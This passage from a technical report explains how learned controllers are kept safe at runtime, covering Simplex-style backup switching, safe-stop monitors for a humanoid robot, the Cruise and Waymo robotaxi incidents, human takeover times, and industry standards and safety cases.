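If control of the server hall switched to the backup at 25.8 °C and back to the learned controller at 25.7 °C, small changes in the readings could make control alternate every few minutes. Frequent switching wears out equipment, and a chiller that has just stopped may not be able to restart when the backup next tries to run it. The usual solution is hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the learned controller might get control back only after the air has stayed below 25.3 °C for 30 minutes.

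Phan and colleagues used hysteresis for a simulated rover. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the backup takes over if the next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The learned controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Musau and colleagues instead required 25 consecutive safe checks, or 1.25 seconds, before switching back. The factory heating network in Darmstadt used the same temperature range for switching in both directions, so it may switch rapidly near the edge of that range.

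Even after the plant has settled, the learned controller may repeat its mistake if the same conditions recur. Phan and colleagues therefore also propose simulating the learned controller from the current state and returning control only if it would not trigger another switch within a set time.

The cause of the switch should determine whether software can reverse it. After a brief jump in load, the server hall's software could return control to the learned controller automatically. After a sensor fault, an unexplained switch or several switches in one day, the backup should stay in control until an engineer has investigated. In the original Simplex design, a person always had to re-enable the advanced controller.

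### Retraining while the backup is in control

Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues, improves the learned controller while the backup controller runs the plant. The learned controller runs in shadow mode, and the software simulates where each proposed action would have taken the plant. Training heavily penalizes actions that would have taken the plant outside the recoverable set.

On the simulated rover, the backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates. The team then tested the controller without the backup from 1,000 random starting points. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the test is weak evidence of how the controller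 would perform in new surroundings.

Their other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls blood sugar with insulin. The backup turned off the insulin pump, but this can't undo an overdose, so it had to take over before the patient had received too much. Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the learned controller, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The switching rule protected only against dangerously low blood sugar, because turning off the pump can't lower high blood sugar.

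The penalty appears to be essential. When controllers for a simulated pendulum were trained using only the backup's safe replacement actions, every test run ended with the controller proposing an unrecoverable action. No test run ended this way when training included the penalty.

The Simplex safety argument doesn't depend on the learned controller, so it still holds after retraining. However, retraining makes earlier efficiency measurements less useful, and a worse policy could leave the backup in control for most of the day.

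### A wrapper that protects a goal

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, also combine a learned policy with a backup, but do so to guarantee that the system eventually reaches a goal and stays there. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, stores the critic's highest estimate so far of the learned policy's future reward. The learned policy acts when the current estimate exceeds this record by a set amount. Otherwise, the method chooses randomly between the learned policy and the backup, and the probability of choosing the learned policy shrinks over time.

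The estimates have an upper limit and each new record must beat the last by a minimum amount, so there can be only a finite number of records. For example, if the estimates start at −100, can't exceed 0 and must rise by at least 5 each time, there can be at most 20 new records. The random turns also stop eventually. From some point on, only the backup acts, so if the backup always reaches the goal, the combined system does too.

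Malaniya and colleagues ran 100 trials of each configuration on four simulated tasks. The table shows their results for three tasks with well-trained policies, under a setting that relies mostly on the backup. Each cell gives the average return, where higher is better, and the share of trials that ended at the goal.

| Task | Backup alone | Learned policy alone | CALF-Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −373, 100% | −341, 77% | −203, 100% |
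| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −763, 100% | −625, 92% | −481, 100% |
| Steering an underwater vehicle | −660, 100% | −539, 100% | −498, 100% |

On the fourth task, in which a robot could collect a treasure before reaching its goal, the wrapper raised the return from the backup's −30 to 33, and the robot also ended at the goal in every trial. On the pole task, the wrapper was not a statistically significant improvement on the learned policy alone.

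With an early, poor version of the underwater vehicle's learned policy, the wrapper still reached the goal every time, but its return was −1,889, much worse than the backup's −660. Giving even a well-trained policy too many random turns could leave the backup too little time to reach the goal. With one such setting on the robot task, the wrapper reached the goal in only 6% of trials. This is consistent with the guarantee, which sets no deadline for reaching the goal.

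Malaniya and colleagues stress that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of limits. In the server hall, it could guarantee that the air eventually returns to 25 °C, but the air might pass 27 °C first. Each design therefore needs different evidence:

| Design | What engineers must establish | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | The backup works from every state in the recoverable set | The plant's limits |
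| Black-Box Simplex | The first plan is safe and the check never accepts an unsafe one | The plant's limits |
| Neural Simplex | The same as for the original Simplex | The plant's limits, even during retraining |
| CALF-Wrapper | The backup always reaches the goal eventually | Reaching the goal, with no protection for limits on the way |

### The cost of switching early

The learned controller saves energy only while it is in control. If it would save 10% but runs the server hall for just 40% of the time, the overall saving is about 4%. Musau and colleagues measured how much control their learned controllers kept on the simulated track with obstacles:

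| Learned controller | Share of time at 0.5 m/s | At 1.0 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based, trained by imitation | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Laser-based, trained by imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Neural network, trained by reinforcement learning | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| Linear policy, trained by reinforcement learning | 67% | 46% | 27% |

Some of this loss occurred because the prediction cautiously assumed that the car would hold the same steering command for a full second. A more accurate prediction can allow a later switch. The server hall calculation assumed that the air would keep warming at the full rate until the backup stopped it. If tests showed that the warming always slowed steadily over the eight minutes, the air would gain 0.4 °C instead of 0.8 °C, and the switch could come at 26.2 °C.

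Checking specific plans can also reduce unnecessary intervention. In a simulation with four F-16s, the collision-avoidance networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex allowed them to pass within 1,600 feet, so they could fly closer to their intended routes.

Switching too early can reduce safety if people respond by disabling the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn off the F-16 system. To avoid such recoveries, its designers had asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they aimed for the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery.

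### Reducing speed or functions first

Engineers can often keep the learned controller running with less authority instead of replacing it. For a vehicle, the simplest step is to slow down. Phan and colleagues' rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from 0.8 metres per second, but only 0.05 metres from half that speed, so slowing down makes the recoverable set larger. In Musau and colleagues' tests on a model car, all four learned controllers kept control for longer at lower speeds. This is indirect evidence for slowing down in response to a warning, because they set the speed before each run.

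Postponing computing work that isn't urgent could reduce the server hall's load. If this halved the fastest possible warming to 0.05 °C a minute, the switching point would rise from 25.8 to 26.25 °C. The software could also limit the learned controller to adjusting the fans while the old rules run the chillers.

A backup can also replace a single layer of control. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone design with separate checks on its mission planning, route, guidance and basic stability. If the route planner fails, a simpler one can take over while the guidance and stability controls keep running.

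Each reduced mode needs its own tests, because the old rules may behave differently when they control the chillers but not the fans. Backups can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden zone. A combined backup could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more to develop. For the server hall, two reduced modes that engineers test regularly are probably more useful than ten tried only in simulation.

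## Safe stops and human takeover

The backups described so far keep the plant running, but some systems have no second controller that can do this. No simple set of rules can drive a car through a city if the learned controller fails, so the car has to stop or get help from a person. A safe stop brings a system to a state in which it can wait without causing harm.

Some systems have no obvious safe state. Switching off the server hall's cooling plant would make things worse, because the servers would keep producing heat. The safe stop there is to shut down the servers, which interrupts their work. A walking robot that loses power falls over, and a stopped car can block an ambulance.

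### An emergency stop for a humanoid robot

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied the emergency stop of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot's task was to take an object from a cart on a conveyor, carry it elsewhere and put it down. The emergency stop leaves the power on and starts a controller that brings the robot to a standing posture with its arms in a default position. This may fail if the robot is mid-step or has a hand inside the cart.

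Let $x$ be the robot's state when the stop begins. The probability that the stop succeeds is

$$V(x) = \Pr\left(\text{standing posture within } T_{\max}, \text{ no failure on the way} \mid x\right)$$

A failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint that passes its limit. A state $x$ is stoppable if $V(x)$ is at least $\alpha$, a level of confidence that the engineers choose. The stoppable states resemble the recoverable set in a Simplex design, except that the stop controller has to reach an end point. A better stop controller would make more states stoppable.

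Exact calculation is impractical for so many joints, and failed stops could wreck a real robot. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, the monitor, on simulated stops:

1. They recorded the robot performing its task.
2. They set the simulator to one of the recorded states.
3. They ran the stop controller and labelled the state 1 if the stop succeeded and 0 if it failed.
4. They trained the network to predict the label from the state.

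Each simulated stop either succeeds or fails, but the network can still learn a probability. If stops from very similar states succeed 80% of the time, the usual training loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.8. Sun and colleagues' loss also includes weights to correct for the smaller number of failures, which shift the output. If each failure counted four times as much as a success, the loss would be lowest at 0.8/(0.8 + 4 × 0.2), or 0.5. Engineers therefore can't read the output as a true probability and have to choose the alarm threshold by testing.

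### Sampling where the monitor is wrong

Most moments in a recorded run are easy to classify, so spreading the simulated stops evenly wastes many of them. Sun and colleagues began with three runs and added three more in each round. After each round, they measured the monitor's errors on separate validation data and used the largest errors to define an "importance region", where the monitor was doing badly. They then drew new states from the mixture

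$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{task}}(x) + \beta\,p_{\text{imp}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of states during the task, $p_{\text{imp}}$ is the same distribution restricted to the importance region, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling concentrates there. In practice, they tested moments close together wherever a run entered the region and far apart elsewhere.

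The table shows the results in simulation.

| Sampling | Recorded runs | Simulated stops | Stoppable states classified correctly | Unstoppable states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

For the same 54 runs, concentrated sampling needed 42% fewer stops than even sampling and was almost as accurate. With about the same number of stops, it recognised many more of the unstoppable states, but it drew on 54 runs instead of 30, so some of that gain may come from the greater variety. Checking this would require a comparison with about 7,300 stops spread evenly over 54 runs, which is missing. Concentrated sampling did not collect a larger share of failures, which made up about 27% of its data and 29% of the evenly sampled data.

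If someone had pressed the button at a random moment in the simulated task, the stop would have failed more than a quarter of the time. The stop controller had no information about the robot's surroundings, so most failures were collisions of the upper body while the legs stayed still. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up the object or putting it down.

Engineers can make the monitor more cautious by setting a stricter threshold. In another simulated test, the monitor classified about 94% of both stoppable and unstoppable states correctly at one threshold. At a stricter one, it caught 99.4% of unstoppable states but recognised only 62% of stoppable ones. The 99.4% figure describes one network's accuracy on simulated states and leaves out failures of the sensors, the computer and the stop controller. It therefore doesn't justify Sun and colleagues' claim that detection above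 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability. When the floor had more grip than in training, the monitor's accuracy on unstoppable states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the robot tipping over the edges of its feet as it brakes.

On five new runs recorded with the real robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of unstoppable states and 70.0% of stoppable states. The labels used to score it appear to come from simulated stops that began in the recorded states, so the test doesn't show how often the physical robot would have stopped safely. Because the monitor misjudged 30% of stoppable states, it would often interrupt the robot unnecessarily if every warning triggered a stop.

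Once the robot's arm is inside the cart, starting the stop controller may cause the collision that the monitor predicts, so either the monitor has to trigger the stop earlier or the robot has to withdraw its arm first. Sun and colleagues suggest a second recovery controller for this purpose but have not built one.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless vehicle's safe stop is meant to end in a minimal risk condition, which the engineering body SAE defines in its J3016 standard as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the definition does not require the risk to be minimal, despite the name.

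The robotaxi company Cruise matched the type of stop to the severity of the fault, allowing the car fewer places to stop as faults got worse. An investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator lists five levels. At the first two, the car could keep driving and return to its base for repair. At the third, it pulled over to the side of the road. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering out of dangerous places such as intersections. At the fifth, it stopped quickly in its own lane.

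In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not pause.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board was driving through San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The times below come from Koopman and from an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, included in Cruise's filing.

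| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The car detects something in its path and sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
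| 5.8 s | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. According to Exponent, the main cause was that the software misidentified the type of collision. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision required the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software kept the car moving to find a better place to stop.

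The monitor that finally stopped the car detected that the wheels were turning at different speeds. It did not recognise a person either, although one of the cameras had shown her legs throughout. Without the monitor, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision and not move until its software has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Koopman also suspects that public criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets encouraged the company to make them pull over so readily.

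California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of its driving software. The remedy was an update to the collision software. According to Cruise, the car would have stayed where it was if it had been running the update. The update fixes one wrong diagnosis. Koopman's waiting rule would also help when the software misreads a collision in some other way, but it would leave more lanes blocked.

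### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo's cars caused trouble by staying still during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to almost a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

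There was little disruption for the first few hours. Waymo reports in a filing to the state regulator that requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 pm. Replies took longer, and some cars waited at the intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though it may be counting separate stoppages rather than individual cars, since Waymo's entire fleet was about 3,000 cars two months later. City dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San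 Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes.

Waymo's cars had correctly detected that the signals were dark. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem was operational management, not the cars' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and had not adapted them to its much larger fleet.

In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director says the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals no longer need confirmation from remote staff. This removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars cross safely without one. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence because remote staff had confirmed some of them. By the rule of three, even 7,000 unaided crossings without a collision would show only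 that fewer than about one crossing in 2,300 ends in a collision.

### How well people take over

How quickly a person can take over depends mostly on what they were doing beforehand. Exponent's analysis assumes that someone who is already driving needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected hazard and 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected one at night.

People who have been letting the car drive can need much longer to take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over at motorway speed when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds. Drivers who had been busy with another task were generally slower, and their times varied more.

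In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation switched off. If a system allows ten seconds for a takeover, the driver may therefore respond in time but still be steering badly when those ten seconds end.

Reports from real roads give a much shorter time. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, analysed reports that companies testing automated cars had sent to the California authorities, and found that test drivers took control in 0.83 seconds on average. These drivers were trained, and their job was to watch for failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary owners would take control. The companies also supplied the data themselves.

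Even professional safety drivers can stop paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The car's sensors had first detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact, enough time for an attentive driver to brake.

The evidence on manual skill comes mostly from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while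 the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

If the same holds in the server hall, operators should practise working out what has gone wrong, because that is harder than setting a valve by hand. They also need time to do it. If an operator takes 20 minutes to answer an alarm, log in and find the fault, air warming at 0.1 °C a minute would get 2 °C hotter, so the backup controller has to hold the temperature until the operator is ready. Alarm fatigue would make the delay longer.

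Remote assistants for driverless cars also have to join a situation they have not been watching. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started moving about three seconds earlier. Companies publish few figures from normal operation. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies in an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey disclosed how often their remote staff intervene. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

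### When a whole fleet needs help at once

A company can share a few remote assistants among many cars because the cars normally need help at different times. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That ratio relies on requests for help being spread out, but in a power cut every car in the area meets the same problem in the same hour.

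A rough calculation with invented workloads shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so that 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. Each car in the blackout drives for four minutes, reaches a dark signal and asks for confirmation. With $N$ cars in the area, once all the assistants are busy, the average time from request to answer is

$$R = \frac{N}{140} - 4 \ \text{minutes}$$

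The assistants can keep up with at most 630 cars. With 500, each car gets an answer in about 30 seconds. With 1,000, each car waits more than three minutes at every dark signal, and with 2,000 it waits more than ten. The real delays would be worse, because a waiting car holds up other cars, which may then need help too.

A fault in shared software or communications could have a similar effect. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan at about the same time. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes, but gives no confirmed cause.

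The most direct remedy is to reduce requests, as Waymo did with its message to the fleet. If the cars in the example needed confirmation at only one dark signal in five, the assistants could handle nearly 2,900 cars. A company can also limit how many cars operate in an affected area. In December, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began. It would have acted earlier under a rule that sent cars home as soon as replies slowed, although cars already stuck in traffic could not have left.

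Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse. Some cars were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival could end up trying to move a car that had no room to move. Staff would need to free the car at the front first, which requires software that treats the fleet as one system. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a way of ranking problems by urgency and given its hotline staff more training. It declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have more capacity. No public results show how the new arrangements would perform in another large power cut.

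Each car needs a way to get out of traffic without remote help, because more staff and better queues would not help if the mobile network failed too. Operators need people nearby who can move any car that gets stuck. Smith also calls for companies and city officials to plan together for lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and blocked roads.

Such plans have to cover more than the last emergency. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. This time they had run out of charge in gridlock, which a message about dark traffic signals could not have prevented.

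## Official guidance, standards and the safety case

Most official advice to operators on planning for such failures is voluntary or not yet in force. The broadest document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote with seven other agencies, including the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Britain, Germany and Canada. It advises organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks, on adding AI to the computers that control physical equipment.

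### What the 2025 guidance asks of operators

The agencies advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If not, operators should start testing the AI system on infrastructure built for testing, where rough simulations let engineers try many versions quickly. Later tests should use more realistic systems, including real hardware, that are still separate from the working plant. Operators should move the AI system to the working plant only after enough of this testing, and should continue testing it there.

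The agencies also advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. In the server hall, a person who had to approve 288 decisions a day would probably start approving them out of habit. Google's operators found that even carrying out recommendations by hand took too much effort. The agencies suggest involving a person at particular thresholds or changes of state, which is more practical. For example, the learned controller could adjust the fans by itself but ask an operator before stopping a chiller.

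For operation, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators:

- record a known good state and the thresholds for safe behaviour
- decide in advance what level of performance or safety will trigger a return to non-AI control
- keep a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation
- write procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI system, and add its failures to their incident plans
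- keep staff in practice at manual operation and at checking the AI system's output against other sensors

These recommendations cover most of the measures in the earlier sections, but they include no numbers, such as how long to test, how accurate a simulator must be or how quickly the failsafe must work. That is understandable in advice meant for dams as well as traffic systems. But the server hall's operator could follow every recommendation and still set the system to switch to the backup at 26.5 °C, which is too late to keep the air within its limit.

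The two worked examples are also easier cases than a learned controller. Both concern software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, and in one of them the software can only read the plant's data. A wrong prediction may lead somebody to replace a part too early, but it can't overheat a room.

Two of the recommendations need care when applied to a learned controller. The agencies advise operators to keep refining models with new data, but each retrained policy needs to be tested again. They also suggest that safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. In the server hall, an anomaly detector would be useful alongside the 25.8 °C switching point but should not replace it. Engineers can calculate what the switching point protects against, whereas what an anomaly detector catches depends on its training data.

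The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing, so operators of physical plants can't simply take the missing numbers from them.

### Standards and rules for particular industries

Developers need more specific evidence to follow the documents for individual industries. In aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes how to build protection around software that engineers can't fully verify. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. UL 4600, a US standard now in its third edition (2023), covers the evaluation of driverless cars and other autonomous products. The UN has drawn up rules for automated driving, and ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial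 robots.

| Document | Is it binding? | Main evidence | Controllers that keep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | No | A verified monitor, switch and backup around the unverified software | Possible in principle, because safety depends on the parts around the software |
| EASA proposal | No, it is a proposal | Assurance of the learning process, human factors and risk mitigation | Not covered, and reinforcement learning is to follow later |
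| UL 4600 | No | A safety case with independent assessment | Possible if the safety case remains valid after each change |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet | An audited safety management system, a safety case, tests and monitoring in service | Undecided |
| ISO 10218 | Not by itself | A risk assessment and verified safety functions | No special approval route |

#### Aircraft

Aircraft makers normally show that software is safe by strictly controlling how they design and test it. An ASTM standard offers runtime assurance as an alternative for functions that are too complex for this approach or were not developed to aerospace standards. Runtime assurance resembles the Simplex architecture, and its protective components still have to meet design-assurance requirements. The standard's keywords include "reinforcement learning" and "adaptive", so it is clearly meant to cover learned controllers.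 An earlier edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), was meant for applicants to use in showing an aviation authority that they complied with its rules, but it doesn't oblige the authority to accept the result.

EASA's approach puts more weight on how developers build the learned component. They have to define the conditions in which it will operate and justify their data and training. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and applies to AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A policy that learned by trial and error to fly an aircraft alone, like those on the X-62A, would fall outside the proposal because of both its training method and its autonomy. EASA's existing guidance also assumes that developers freeze a model before approval.

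#### Automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved its rules for automated driving in June 2026. The rules require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, and also test on tracks and real roads. Once its vehicles are in service, it must monitor them and report on their performance.

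The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The second version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no force until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, notes in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that signatories should start that process or explain in writing why they can't. The EU has had its own binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and China's mandatory standard will apply to new vehicle types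 from July 2027.

Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the UN rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark. This suits a technology that no fixed set of tests can cover, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objects that comparing a system with a "competent and careful human driver" is not enough without objective criteria. It also warns that in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become paperwork that nobody outside the company reviews. British officials have found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provisions for assessing them.

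Work on the gaps has begun, and amendments are due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper on remote support that raises the possibility of rules for what a car must do when expected remote help does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025. The work also covers whether software may adapt its own parameters, and end-to-end driving, in which one network does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan has pointed out that engineers may be unable to reproduce an end-to-end system's failures or trace their causes after an accident.

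#### Industrial robots

ISO 10218 concentrates on safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, which must be reliable whatever program moves the robot. A learned policy can therefore change without altering these functions, although a new task or faster movement may require a new risk assessment. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that they comply with machinery law. The EU's new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is stricter when the safety function itself learns, and requires an outside body to assess it.

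### Approving planned changes in advance

If every update needs a new approval, manufacturers have less reason to make improvements, including safety improvements, but if updates need no approval, a manufacturer can test one policy and sell another. UN officials leaned towards the stricter rule in a draft resolution on AI in vehicles. Under the draft, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, updates from AI should not significantly modify a certified function unless certification resumes. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company develops, checks and changes its models, so that the company would not need a new approval for each update.

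The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme between these extremes for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. A plan may include updates that software installs automatically, so the scheme can cover a device that keeps learning within stated bounds.

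A similar plan for the server hall might allow monthly retraining on new plant data, provided the input measurements and the range of setpoints stayed the same. Each new policy would have to pass a fixed set of simulated heatwaves and chiller failures, then spend a week in shadow mode. The engineers would keep the previous version ready to restore. Raising the working limit or adding a new row of servers would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

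The plan also has to account for repetition. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 1% of unsafe policies. If a year's retraining produced twelve unsafe policies, with independent test results, the chance that at least one would pass is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

One remedy is to set a total allowance for errors that shrinks with each update, as Tangri and Calliess's method does. The engineers should also compare every new policy with the one they originally approved, as the hotel controller's team plans to do.

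### How a safety case joins the parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes it as the centre of the UN's approach to automated driving. It begins with a claim precise enough to be false. "The cooling system is safe" would not qualify. For the server hall, the claim could be:

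> While the learned controller is in use, the air entering the servers stays at or below 27 °C, for server loads of 30% to 80%, outdoor temperatures of 0 to 30 °C and no more than one equipment failure at a time.

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the argument would be that the backup always takes over while it can still keep the air temperature within the limit, so the claim holds whatever the network outputs. The safety case has to support each of the four numbers used to set the switching point of 25.8 °C.

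| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Event that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air warms by at most 0.1 °C a minute | Load records, and a test at the lowest cooling the learned controller can command | Software blocks any lower setting | A faster rise, new servers or a wider range of setpoints |
| The backup stops a rise within eight minutes | Monthly timed tests, including some on hot days | The chillers it needs are free to run | A slower test or a major chiller repair |
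| The temperature reading is within 0.3 °C of the truth | Calibration records and a second sensor of another type | The sensors cover the hottest part of the hall | A difference of more than 0.6 °C between the two sensors |
| The local computer checks every minute and can always switch | Tests with false high readings while the learned controller's computer is off | The local computer has its own power supply | A missed check or a change to its software |

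The table omits the learned policy's operating record because the safety case for temperature does not rely on it. Thousands of uneventful hours would support a different claim, that the policy saves energy and seldom needs the backup. The engineers can therefore retrain the policy without revising the safety case for temperature, as long as its range of commands stays the same. The first row of the table depends on that range, because a policy that could switch off all the cooling might let the air warm much faster than 0.1 °C a minute, and the backup would then start too late.

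Writing down the assumptions makes it easier to see what a change affects. If new servers raised the fastest warming to 0.15 °C a minute, the switching point would have to fall to

$$27 - (8 \times 0.15) - 0.3 - (1 \times 0.15) = 25.35\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The plant could run for months after such a change without breaking the limit, so the operator should not wait for a violation before reopening the case. Regulators call early warning signs leading indicators. The European Commission tested two of them on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In comparisons between a crash and a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead gave the crash the higher risk score about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision did so about 83% of the time. GlobalAutoRegs lists the results among the papers for the UN working group. For the server hall,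 equivalent indicators would be how often the backup takes over and how close the air comes to 27 °C, with thresholds that the engineers set in advance.

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may overlook evidence against it. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check the claims. For the server hall, an outside engineer could challenge the argument by asking what single fault would invalidate several rows of the table at once.

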